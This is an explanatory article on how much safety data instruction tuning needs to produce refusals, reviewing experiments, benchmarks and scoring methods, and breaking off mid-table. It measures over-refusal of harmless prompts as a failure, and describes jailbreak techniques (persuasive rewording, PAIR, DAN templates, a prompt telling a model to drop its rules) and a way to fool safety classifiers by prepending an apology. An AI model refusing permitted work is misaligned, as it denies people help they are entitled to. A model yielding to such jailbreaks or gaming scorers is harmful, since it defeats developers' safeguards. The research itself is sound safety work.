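# How much safety data instruction tuning needs to produce refusal behavior

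## How a model is taught to refuse, and how the amount of safety data is counted

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request that its developer considers harmful. Developers teach most of this behavior by including some harmful requests, paired with refusals, in the data that trains the model to follow instructions. The number and kind of these safety examples matter in practice because they take effort to write and check, too few leave the model willing to help with fraud or violence, and badly chosen ones make it refuse harmless requests.

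### From predicting text to refusing

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

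Instruction tuning turns the base model into something that follows requests. The developer collects pairs of requests and good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the loss, the quantity that this training makes as small as possible, for a mix of general and safety data:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\,\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad N = N_{\text{general}} + N_{\text{safety}}$$

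Here *x* is a request, *y* is its answer of *n* tokens, and *N* is the total number of examples of both kinds. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the correct next token, given the request and the answer so far. The formula sums the logarithms over each answer's tokens and averages these sums over all *N* examples.

In an invented training example, the request is "How do I get into my neighbor's email account?" and the answer is "I cannot help with getting into someone else's account." The request serves only as context. The model has to predict "I" from the request, then "cannot" from the request plus "I", and so on. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 5%, because an opening like "First" is more likely, that step adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 90%, the same step adds about 0.1.

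The formula has no term for harm, so a safety example enters the sum the same way as any other example. The model can only learn a general habit of refusing by generalizing from pairs like this one.

Many developers continue with preference tuning, in which each request comes with a better and a worse answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). In its basic form, DPO maximizes

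$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where *y*<sub>c</sub> is the better answer, *y*<sub>r</sub> the worse one, π<sub>ref</sub> the model as it stood before this stage, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant. Each fraction compares an answer's probability now with its probability before, so the total grows when the better answer gains on the worse one. For a harmful request the better answer would be a refusal and the worse one the help. Instruction tuning, by contrast, never shows the model an answer to avoid.

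### Complying, refusing and refusing too much

Harmful compliance means giving the help that a harmful request asks for. Papers report its rate as a compliance rate or an attack success rate, and the criterion varies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only. To separate willingness from skill, it counts any clear attempt at the behavior as compliance, even malicious code that would not run. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 harmful requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and counts an answer as compliance only if it contains substantial content that helps with the request.

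Models can comply far more often with disguised requests, which hide the harmful aim or try to talk the model out of refusing, than with plain requests, which state the aim openly. Xie and colleagues also reworded their requests in 20 ways. A 2024 version of GPT-4o complied with 30% of the original requests, and with 82% to 95% after rewording with one of five persuasion techniques, depending on the technique.

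The WildJailbreak test set is a common measure of how models handle disguised requests. It comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which also supplied a training set. To make the disguises, a program mined real conversations between users and chatbots for jailbreak tactics, then combined several tactics in each new prompt. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports that the dataset has about 262,000 pairs and includes harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. A model trained on the WildJailbreak training set has an advantage on the test set.

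False refusal, the opposite error, is declining a harmless request, usually because it looks like a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts written to provoke false refusal, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

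Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which its developer later described as intentionally unmoderated, fully complied with 64% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and fully or partly refused only four of the 250 safe ones. OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-4 also answered unsafe prompts helpfully until further training taught it to refuse.

Training for helpfulness has this effect partly because the base model has already absorbed plenty of unsafe material in pretraining, and partly because learning to help with ordinary requests carries over to unsafe ones. Lu and colleagues use an approximation in which training on one request and its answer raises the probability of the same answer to other requests, roughly in proportion to how similar the requests are. They measure similarity by comparing how the model's predictions for each request respond to changes in the weights. General data consists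 almost entirely of requests followed by help, and a request for a marketing email is fairly similar to a request for a phishing email, so training on the first also makes the model more likely to help with the second.

The same mechanism produces false refusals. Lu and colleagues compared small sets of harmful prompts, harmless prompts that resemble them, and ordinary prompts. The harmful prompts and their lookalikes stayed close together throughout safety training, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful ones also made it more likely to refuse the lookalikes.

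Helpfulness tends to spill over to unsafe prompts, but not always. The Mistral model still fully or partly refused 36% of them. Its training data is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those refusals came from pretraining text or from stray refusals in the tuning data.

### Three ways to count safety data

The simplest count is the number of safety examples. Another is the safety share, meaning safety examples as a fraction of all examples in the mix. The last is the share of training tokens, which also takes the length of the answers into account. The counts can differ wildly for the very same data. Here is an invented case with 500 refusals of 40 tokens each:

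| | Small mix | Large mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety examples | 500 | 500 |
| General examples | 4,500 | 499,500 |
| Safety share | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average length of a general answer | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Share of training tokens | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| Safety examples per batch of 128 | about 13 | about 1 in every 8 batches |

A batch is the group of examples that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and Tülu 3 used batches of 128. In the small mix, every adjustment includes a push toward refusing, while in the large mix most adjustments push only toward helping. If the small mix produced a model that refuses well, "500 examples are enough" and "10% is enough" would both describe the experiment fairly, but someone with half a million general examples would add very different amounts of safety data depending on which they followed.

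Real mixes are just as hard to compare. Lu and colleagues trained on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals, a safety share of 4.8%. The Tülu 3 instruction-tuning mix has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (11.8%) come from three safety datasets. Tülu 3 therefore has 111 times as many safety examples but only about two and a half times the share. Some of the Tülu 3 safety examples are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and have helpful answers, so the number of refusals is lower. Published claims that a few percent of safety data is enough refer to the share. An experiment that adds safety examples to a fixed general set raises all three counts at once, so it cannot show which of them matters.

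The share of tokens deserves more attention than it gets, because the standard loss weights every response token equally. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) calculated that citation strings made up 81% of the loss weight in a set of legal questions, and the answers themselves 5%. Refusals tend to be short, so they also get little of the weight.

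Two teams could train on identical data and still give refusals very different weight, depending on their software. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used training library could weight either every token or every example equally, depending on how it split up a batch. If a batch contains a 40-token refusal and a 400-token answer, the refusal gets 9% of the weight when tokens are weighted equally and half when examples are. Lambert and colleagues chose equal weight per token, which generally worked better for their early data mixes.

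The token share can also be misleading, because safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern known as shallow alignment. A short refusal has as many of these first tokens as a long essay, so its share of the total tokens may understate its effect.

### How researchers score the answers

Every figure for compliance or refusal depends on sorting answers into those two groups. People do this best. For XSTest, two annotators labeled each answer and agreed on 94% to 98% of them, depending on the model. But labeling by hand is slow, so most studies use a program instead.

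The simplest method is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains, or opens with, a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It can both miss refusals and count other answers as refusals. Röttger and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 answering a question about disposing of a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", which was counted as a refusal. On the unsafe prompts, keyword matching found refusals in 7.5% of the Mistral model's answers, while annotators found them in 36%. It still ranked the five models they tested in roughly the right order. A phrase detector did worse in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), where it labeled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the truly unsafe ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists the common sources of error: soft refusals that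 avoid the stock phrases, partial help, and full help after a cautious preface.

Keyword matching can miss refusals, which is a particular problem for research on safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a safety answer into the refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and the reason for refusing. A model trained only on the reasons could decline every harmful request, and a program that searches for the statement could still count it as compliant.

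Trained classifiers are models that have learned the sorting task from labeled answers. HarmBench includes one, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Xie and colleagues checked several scorers against human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword matching reached 0.37, the HarmBench classifier 0.53 and another classifier, WildGuard, 0.61. A small model they trained on their own labels reached 0.81. Some of that gap probably reflects different definitions of compliance, since their model had learned the definition they used.

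Classifiers also learn shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful answers, which were otherwise unchanged. This switched WildGuard's label from harmful to harmless for 38% of the answers. Neutral sentences did so less than 1% of the time. The likely cause is WildGuard's training data, in which every refusal of a harmful prompt is labeled "unharmful". A half-trained model that apologizes and then complies with a harmful request could score well for the same reason.

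*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such classifiers, including the one from HarmBench, with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. Most of the answers responded to disguised requests or other attacks. People labeled only those answers that another automatic scorer had already marked as harmful, and they agreed with that mark in just 1,437 cases. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that almost any scorer gets right, so the finding is a reason to distrust high attack success rates more than low ones.

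The remaining method is to use a general-purpose model as a judge. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.79 with no special training, and the judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reached 0.86 against one human annotator. However, GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the Mistral model's worst answers, and it mostly missed partial refusals. *MUSE* (2026) found less agreement between its judge and people, with a kappa of 0.61 on one version of the boundary, but some answers are in between, and two people agreed with each other no better, at 0.56.

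The choice of scorer can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time under a rule-based scorer, but 64% and 36% of the time with a model as judge. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the number of tokens a model may write before scoring can change the attack success rate by up to 30% under keyword matching. Differences within one study that uses a single scorer are therefore much better evidence than differences between studies.

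### Four senses of "enough"

A developer who asks whether there is enough safety data may mean any of four things. Enough can mean that the model refuses openly harmful requests. A stricter standard is that it also refuses disguised ones, including those with disguises absent from its training data. A model that refused everything would meet both standards, so enough can also mean that the model still answers harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. Finally, it can mean that the model keeps refusing harmful requests after someone trains it further, perhaps on data unrelated to safety.

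## Experiments that add a few hundred to a few thousand safety examples

In most experiments on the amount of safety data, researchers keep the general data fixed, add safety examples in steps, train a fresh copy of the model at each step, and compare the copies. The common claim that safety examples need to make up only a few percent of the training data comes from one such experiment, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023).

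### Where the figure of 3% comes from

In 2023 many people were tuning open models on public instruction sets with little or no safety data, and the tuned models would often help with a crime if asked. Bianchi and colleagues wanted to see how little safety data it would take to change this. They knew of no open dataset for the purpose, so they built one from 2,000 questions drawn at random from a collection published by Anthropic, in which hired workers had tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot (a practice called red teaming). The chatbot's replies often contained no refusal, so the team had GPT-3.5 write new answers and then reviewed them by hand. Most of the new answers declined the request.

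GPT-3.5 also rewrote each question as an instruction, which affected the results. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

The general data consisted of 20,000 instructions drawn at random from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public set of instructions with machine-written answers. The team added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to these instructions. They trained three base models on the mixes, Meta's LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, and Falcon 7B. The results were very similar across the three, and the figures below are for LLaMA 7B.

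The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of training that freezes the model's original weights and learns a small addition to some of them. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix *W*, the tuned model multiplies by

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than *W*. Bianchi and colleagues set *r* to 4 and α to 16, and adapted two matrices in each layer of LLaMA. For the 7B model, this meant training about 2 million numbers, or 0.03% of the total. They trained for four passes over the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out examples.

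The table shows how much safety data each run used and its results on two of the general benchmarks. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, and the AlpacaEval column shows how often ChatGPT rated the model's answer above an older OpenAI model's.

| Safety examples added | Safety share | Average number per batch of 128 | BoolQ accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 77.2% | 30.2% |
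| 100 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 76.9% | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 1.9 | 77.2% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 3.1 | 77.1% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 6.1 | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 8.9 | 77.3% | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 11.6 | 77.1% | 33.0% |

The 3% figure comes from the paper's abstract, which equates it with a few hundred examples. No run had exactly that safety share, which falls between the shares in the runs with 500 and 1,000 safety examples.

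### Less harm, then more false refusals

LLaMA 7B tuned without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions, by the team's count. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, even though about half of the batches in that run would have contained none. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples reduced it greatly. It fell on several test sets, including hate speech, controversial topics and dangerous physical advice, such as an instruction to explain why drivers should push a potato into the exhaust pipe to reduce pollution. Two team members who compared answers without knowing which model had written them also found the models with 500 and 2,000 safety examples safer.

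The main measure was a mean harm score from a small language model trained on the ratings, from 0 to 4, that red-team workers had given their own conversations. This score can fall because the tested model refuses more often or because its bad answers become milder, so it does not translate into a refusal rate. The team also noticed that the scorer, having seen only red-team conversations, rated helpful answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. The decline in harm still appeared with a second scorer, trained with 2,000 helpful conversations added, and with OpenAI's content moderation tool.

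Later papers have overstated the precision of Bianchi and colleagues' result. Lu and colleagues cite it as showing that when refusal pairs make up about 5% of the training data, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 5% is close to the share in the run with 1,000 safety examples, but Bianchi and colleagues never reported the 95% figure.

Adding safety data barely changed general ability. BoolQ accuracy stayed within half a percentage point, scores on two other question-answering benchmarks changed just as little, and the AlpacaEval win rates differed by no more than chance would explain. Training so few weights may have helped preserve these scores. The only sign of harm was on ordinary Alpaca instructions, where a separate model that scores answer quality rated the version without safety data higher only slightly more than half the time.

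None of these benchmarks contains many harmless prompts that look harmful, and safety training made the models worse at handling such prompts. The team tested this with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly refused more than half of them, and false refusals became more common as the number of safety examples grew. When the two authors compared answers to these prompts, they often preferred the model with no safety training.

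Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few examples like those in XSTest. This seems plausible, because the safety data came entirely from red-team questions, nearly all answered with refusals. Nothing in it taught the model that killing weeds is different from killing a person. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that adding too many safety examples during later fine-tuning made models reject harmless queries.

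The wording of the examples mattered too. When the team trained models on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the models became safer but still complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions did. A half-and-half mix worked about as well as instructions alone. Training on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", therefore offers less protection against instructions such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", even though the two ask for the same thing. A developer who collects safety examples in a single format could easily overestimate how much they cover.

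The choice of prompt can hide unsafe behavior. In a related test, even the model tuned without any safety data answered safely when asked for its opinion with prompts that began "Do you think that". The same model wrote harmful text on the same topics when instructed to.

Some models also get safety data by accident. Guanaco, an open model tuned on volunteers' conversations from the Open Assistant project, gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50, compared with 44 for LLaMA tuned on Alpaca. Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign that the Open Assistant data contains some safety examples. A mix described as having "no safety data" may therefore contain some, and the number of safety examples a developer still has to add depends on what is already there.

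The researchers used no more than 2,000 safety examples, though they were certain that adding more would damage the model at some point. They tested only plain requests and expected skilled attackers to find jailbreaks. They also did not know whether the number of examples needed to bring harm below a given level depends on the model's size.

### Llama 2's larger experiment

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an earlier, larger version of this experiment, which Meta ran while developing its Llama 2 chat models. Meta trained six versions of the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score improved and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant, which Meta's researchers attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

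The two experiments found effects in the same direction, but their results are hard to compare. Meta's 1% version had about 1,000 safety examples, the same number as one of the runs by Bianchi and colleagues, but a safety share of only 0.1% instead of 4.8%. The Meta version that matches the 4.8% share had 50,000 safety examples. Meta's scores came from its own reward models, which are trained on human preferences to rate answers, so they don't give a rate of harmful compliance either. Meta's report is also unclear about which stage of training it tested. It says the safety data was used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model's ratings of its answers, but it then describes ordinary tuning of the pretrained model for two passes over the data.

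False refusals also rose with the amount of safety data here. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with the whole pool, so Meta would have seen almost no sign of the problem if it had tested only those. They were much more common on 210 prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a candy.

For the released models, Meta stopped collecting handwritten safe answers after "only a few thousand". By then the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the annotators did, so the team switched to RLHF to teach it subtler ones. A few thousand demonstrations were enough to establish the behavior, but Meta then did much more safety training, so the released models' safety record cannot be credited to those demonstrations.

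### Reasoning models and the 1,000-example set

Both experiments used models that answer directly. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and training them on mathematics and code does not make them reliably safer. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, complied with 60% of plain harmful requests.

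Zhang and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions from HarmBench with 20 jailbreak templates, so their safety examples, unlike those of Bianchi and colleagues, were disguised requests. Larger models wrote the reasoning and answers, and an automatic filter removed the unsafe ones. Most runs used 1,000 of the remaining examples plus 100 harmless prompts from XSTest with helpful answers. They tested the trained models on 50 harmful questions from a different benchmark in three forms: plain, reworded to be persuasive, and attacked with PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the prompt based on the target's answers.

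They then tested 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Going from 100 to 1,000 substantially cut the attack success rate for every reasoning style they tried and slightly increased false refusals. Mathematics and programming scores were stable at every size. They concluded that a moderate number, such as 1,000, is sufficient. They ran this comparison only on the 7B model, and each kind of attack had only 50 test questions, so one changed answer moves its result by two percentage points.

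*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the best-known safety dataset for reasoning models, also has 1,000 examples. Wang, Tu and colleagues drew on studies in which small, carefully chosen datasets improved general reasoning, and on LIMA, a similar dataset for ordinary instruction tuning. They began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with a written policy for its category, and produced a chain of thought that applied the policy, followed by an answer.

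GPT-4o then graded every example from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe and helpful, whether the reasoning used only the relevant rules, and whether it was logical and matched the final answer. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. To get from there to 1,000 without losing variety, the team gave each example *x* a score for removal,

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s(x)\cdot p_c(x)$$

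where *p*<sub>s</sub> is the proportion of the remaining examples that come from the same source and *p*<sub>c</sub> the proportion in the same category. If either proportion was below average, the score was zero. They removed the example with the highest score, recalculated and repeated until 1,000 were left, so the cuts fell on the most crowded sources and topics.

Training for five passes through this set raised the average share of safe answers on four benchmarks from 45.4% to 93.3% for the 7B model, and from 68.4% to 96.1% for a 32B model. The average gain over five models was 40 percentage points. On WildJailbreak, one of the four benchmarks, which contains disguised requests, the 7B model's share rose from 50.0% to 87.6%. Reasoning scores fell by 1.1 points on average but rose slightly for the 32B model.

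The most direct comparison of quantity used an older dataset called SafeChain, which has 40,000 examples with less detailed reasoning. The 7B model gave safe answers 67.1% of the time after training on a random 1,000 of them and 70.6% after training on all 40,000, a gain of 3.5 points from forty times as much data. Training on 1,000 examples that had passed the STAR-1 pipeline with lower grades raised the rate to 83.9%, and training on the 1,000 with the top grades raised it to 93.3%. For the 1.5B model, going from 1,000 to 40,000 SafeChain examples added 5.2 points, and the four datasets ranked in the same order.

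That is good evidence that improving the quality of examples can help more than adding examples. It is weaker evidence that 1,000 is the right number, because Wang and colleagues chose that size first and then filtered the data down to it.

The STAR-1 models also refused too many harmless requests. Two of them answered only 68.9% of the harmless XSTest prompts on average. The team had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the harmful requests and added as many as 915 of these, with helpful answers, to the training data. This raised the average to 78.1%, while the average share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

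The STAR-1 dataset was already public in 2025, so Zhang and colleagues retested a model trained on it alongside their own. The table shows their results for models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The attack success rate is averaged over the three forms of request.

| Safety data | Safety examples | Attack success rate | False refusals on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 63.3% | 0.8% |
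| One stock refusal, no reasoning | 1,000 | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 1,000 | 38.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning under strict instructions | 1,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| RealSafe-R1, a model from another team | 15,000 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

Four of these models were trained on 1,000 safety examples each, and their attack success rates ranged from 6.7% to 63.3%. The thousand stock refusals had no effect on average, although the same data worked very well on another model, Qwen3-14B. The 7B model refused without reasoning when it detected a harmful request, but it reasoned as before and complied when it failed to detect the harm.

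DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning failed because it often decided to refuse the harmful part of a request but then considered complying with the rest, for instance by keeping the persona the jailbreak asked for. An automatic filter let these examples through because they contained nothing harmful. In a test with 250 examples per run, removing these examples along with the other flawed ones reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, while removing only the other flawed ones did not help.

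In this retest, the STAR-1 model refused every plain request, but 42% of the PAIR attacks succeeded, which is much worse than expected from its WildJailbreak score. PAIR adapts its prompts to the model under attack, whereas the WildJailbreak prompts are fixed. Zhang and colleagues had also trained their own models on jailbreak templates, which probably helped those models.

Much of their low false refusal rate comes from the 100 harmless prompts. With these prompts, average attack success rates were 4.0% to 7.3% and false refusals were at most 12%. Without them, attack success rates fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but false refusals rose to as much as 54.7%. The training and test prompts both came from XSTest, so the benefit on unfamiliar prompts may be smaller. Still, the result without harmless prompts is similar to that of the LLaMA model with 2,000 safety examples, which also had no such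 prompts and refused more than half of a similar test. Here, adding 100 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones seems to reduce false refusals more than removing several hundred refusal examples would.

Researchers disagree about whether more safety data makes a reasoning model less capable. Zhang and colleagues found no loss with up to 2,000 examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding more ordinary safety data moved a model further from its original behavior and lowered its reasoning scores. It used a different 7B model, s1.1-7B, and different data mixes, which might explain why the results differ.

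### Preference tuning

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, so its sample sizes are not quite comparable to those of supervised fine-tuning. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to four models already trained to refuse (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion). They collected 2,949 harmful requests and disguised each with at least 18 jailbreak styles. They then ran part of this set through each model and kept the requests that it answered unsafely. Each training pair contained the model's own unsafe answer, labeled as worse, and a safe answer from an unrelated model, labeled as better.

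The team kept several topics and jailbreak styles out of the training data and tested only on those. Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and most of the gain came within the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved more or less steadily as the data grew. Adding more pairs helped more than adding new topics or new jailbreak styles. The team recommends at least thousands of examples. This is higher than the figure from Bianchi and colleagues, but the task was also harder, because these models had to resist jailbreak styles they had not seen in this training.

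False refusals varied widely between models. The team measured them with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that seem toxic, and counted refusals by keyword matching. Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse many more of these prompts after about 2,000 pairs and refused over 20% of them near 4,000. The other three models' refusal rates stayed roughly stable over the same range. In a further test with up to 100,000 pairs, Qwen-2.5-72B's rate remained stable, but Llama-3.1-8B, when trained with 50,000 pairs, refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of a harder subset.

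Neither size nor learning rate can explain the difference between the two large models. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, was the same for both. Their training pairs did differ, since each model supplied its own unsafe answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no cause in the developers' published reports, but noted that Llama-3.1-70B was both the safest model after training and the one most prone to false refusals. It may respond more strongly to the same amount of safety data.

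Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing harmless requests into the safety data. In reasoning models, however, Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that harmless examples reduced false refusals but made the models modestly less safe. The training methods differ, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues were mainly trying to stop jailbreaks. A developer who cares about false refusals has more reason to follow the results from reasoning models and include harmless requests, at least for instruction tuning.

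### Why the numbers do not carry over

An experiment that changes only the safety data is good evidence of cause. If LLaMA 7B becomes less harmful when 500 safety examples are added to an otherwise identical training mix, those examples are almost certainly responsible. Such experiments can also show that a comparison holds across different amounts of safety data. For example, *Refuse without Refusal* ranked different kinds of safety answers by how many false refusals they caused, and the ranking was the same with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples.

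When the count of safety examples and their share of the training data rise together, the count that worked may not carry over to a new mix. *SafeCoT* (2025) avoids this problem by holding the share at one half. It trained a model that handles images and text on 2,030, 1,000, 500, 200 and 100 unsafe examples, each time adding an equal number of general queries. Even the smallest amounts seemed to improve safety, so a low count can be enough when the share is high.

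*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that received a separate round of safety training after ordinary instruction tuning. When the developers built the refusal examples from 465 harmful prompts instead of 50 and kept the amount of general data fixed, general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and false refusals nearly doubled. These first measurements used only 34 harmless prompts, but the developers then ran a controlled test that varied only the general share, from 10% to 60%. Safety held up to a 30% share and weakened from 40% on, while false refusals fell until 50% and rose again at 60%. The best balance for this model was therefore around 30% to 50% general data, compared with more than 90% in every mix that Bianchi and colleagues used.

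Model size also matters, which partly answers the question Bianchi and colleagues left open. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B model to be comparably safe, and that the larger model was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. The paper gives no percentages for either model, and it reports that data quality mattered more than quantity. The DPO results suggest that size is not the only factor, because Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B after 1,000 pairs.

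The models in these experiments also differed in their prior training. Bianchi and colleagues began with base models and had to teach instruction following and refusal together. The experiments on reasoning models and on DPO began with models that already followed instructions, and some of these already refused most plain harmful requests. Qwen3-14B complied with only 4% of the plain requests in the tests by Zhang and colleagues before they trained it, so it needed almost no additional data to refuse requests of that kind. But it also complied with 84% of the persuasively reworded requests and 92% of the PAIR attacks before that training.

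## Experiments that add tens of thousands of examples, including disguised requests

Bianchi and colleagues used at most 2,000 safety examples, all of them plain requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes experiments with up to 200,000 examples. Half were disguised requests, and there were as many harmless requests as harmful ones. These experiments are the main evidence that robust refusal may take far more than a few hundred examples.

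### Four kinds of safety example

The WildJailbreak training set contains plain and disguised requests, and each of these groups has a harmful and a harmless half.

| | Harmful, with a refusal | Harmless, with a helpful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful requests, which cover 13 categories of risk, and GPT-3.5 wrote detailed refusals that explain the problem and often suggest a lawful alternative. GPT-4 also wrote the plain harmless requests, such as how to exterminate pests at home, which look dangerous or touch on sensitive topics. Many of the categories of harmless requests come from XSTest.

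Each disguised harmful request is paired with the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for its plain version, so the model learns to respond as if the request were not disguised. The disguised harmless requests are worded like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. In one, the user tells the model to drop its existing rules and use coded language, then asks why left-handed people face bias at work.

In the main experiment, the team trained Llama 2 7B, a base model, for two passes over 500,000 examples. Of these, 300,000 were general examples from Tulu2Mix, an instruction set from the Allen Institute for AI, and 200,000 were safety examples from WildJailbreak, with 50,000 of each kind. Safety examples therefore made up 40% of the data, and half of them were refusals.

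### Refusals hidden in the general data

Before adding any safety examples, the team removed refusals from Tulu2Mix by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize, but". They had noticed that some answers to harmful requests began with a refusal and then complied, and they worried that a model could not learn to refuse coherently from such answers.

This cleaning step showed that the safety data hidden in an ordinary instruction set, though flawed, had greatly reduced harmful responses. Llama 2 7B complied with 20.8% of 159 plain HarmBench requests after training on the original mix and 59.1% after training on the filtered one. On ToxiGen, which prompts a model to continue toxic statements about minority groups, toxic output rose from 3.3% to 65.9%.

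As with Guanaco, a mix with "no safety data" may actually contain some, so developers should search their general data before counting their safety examples.

However, the filter also removed answers containing "As an AI language model, I don't have personal", which chatbots often give to harmless questions about their opinions, so not all of the lost refusals concerned harm. The refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell only from 83.0% to 79.5%. The judge for that test counted warnings that an act is improper as refusals, which may have hidden some of the change.

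### From 2,000 to 60,000 examples

To test the effect of the amount of safety data, the team added between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples, drawn equally from the four kinds, to a general mix of 150,000 examples. They had halved the general mix, which made training cheaper. The table shows most of the runs. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of human-written jailbreak templates, which the team combined with HarmBench requests.

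| Safety examples | Safety share | Compliance, plain (HarmBench) | Compliance, disguised (WildJailbreak) | False refusals, disguised harmless | Compliance, DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 0.4% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 33.7% |
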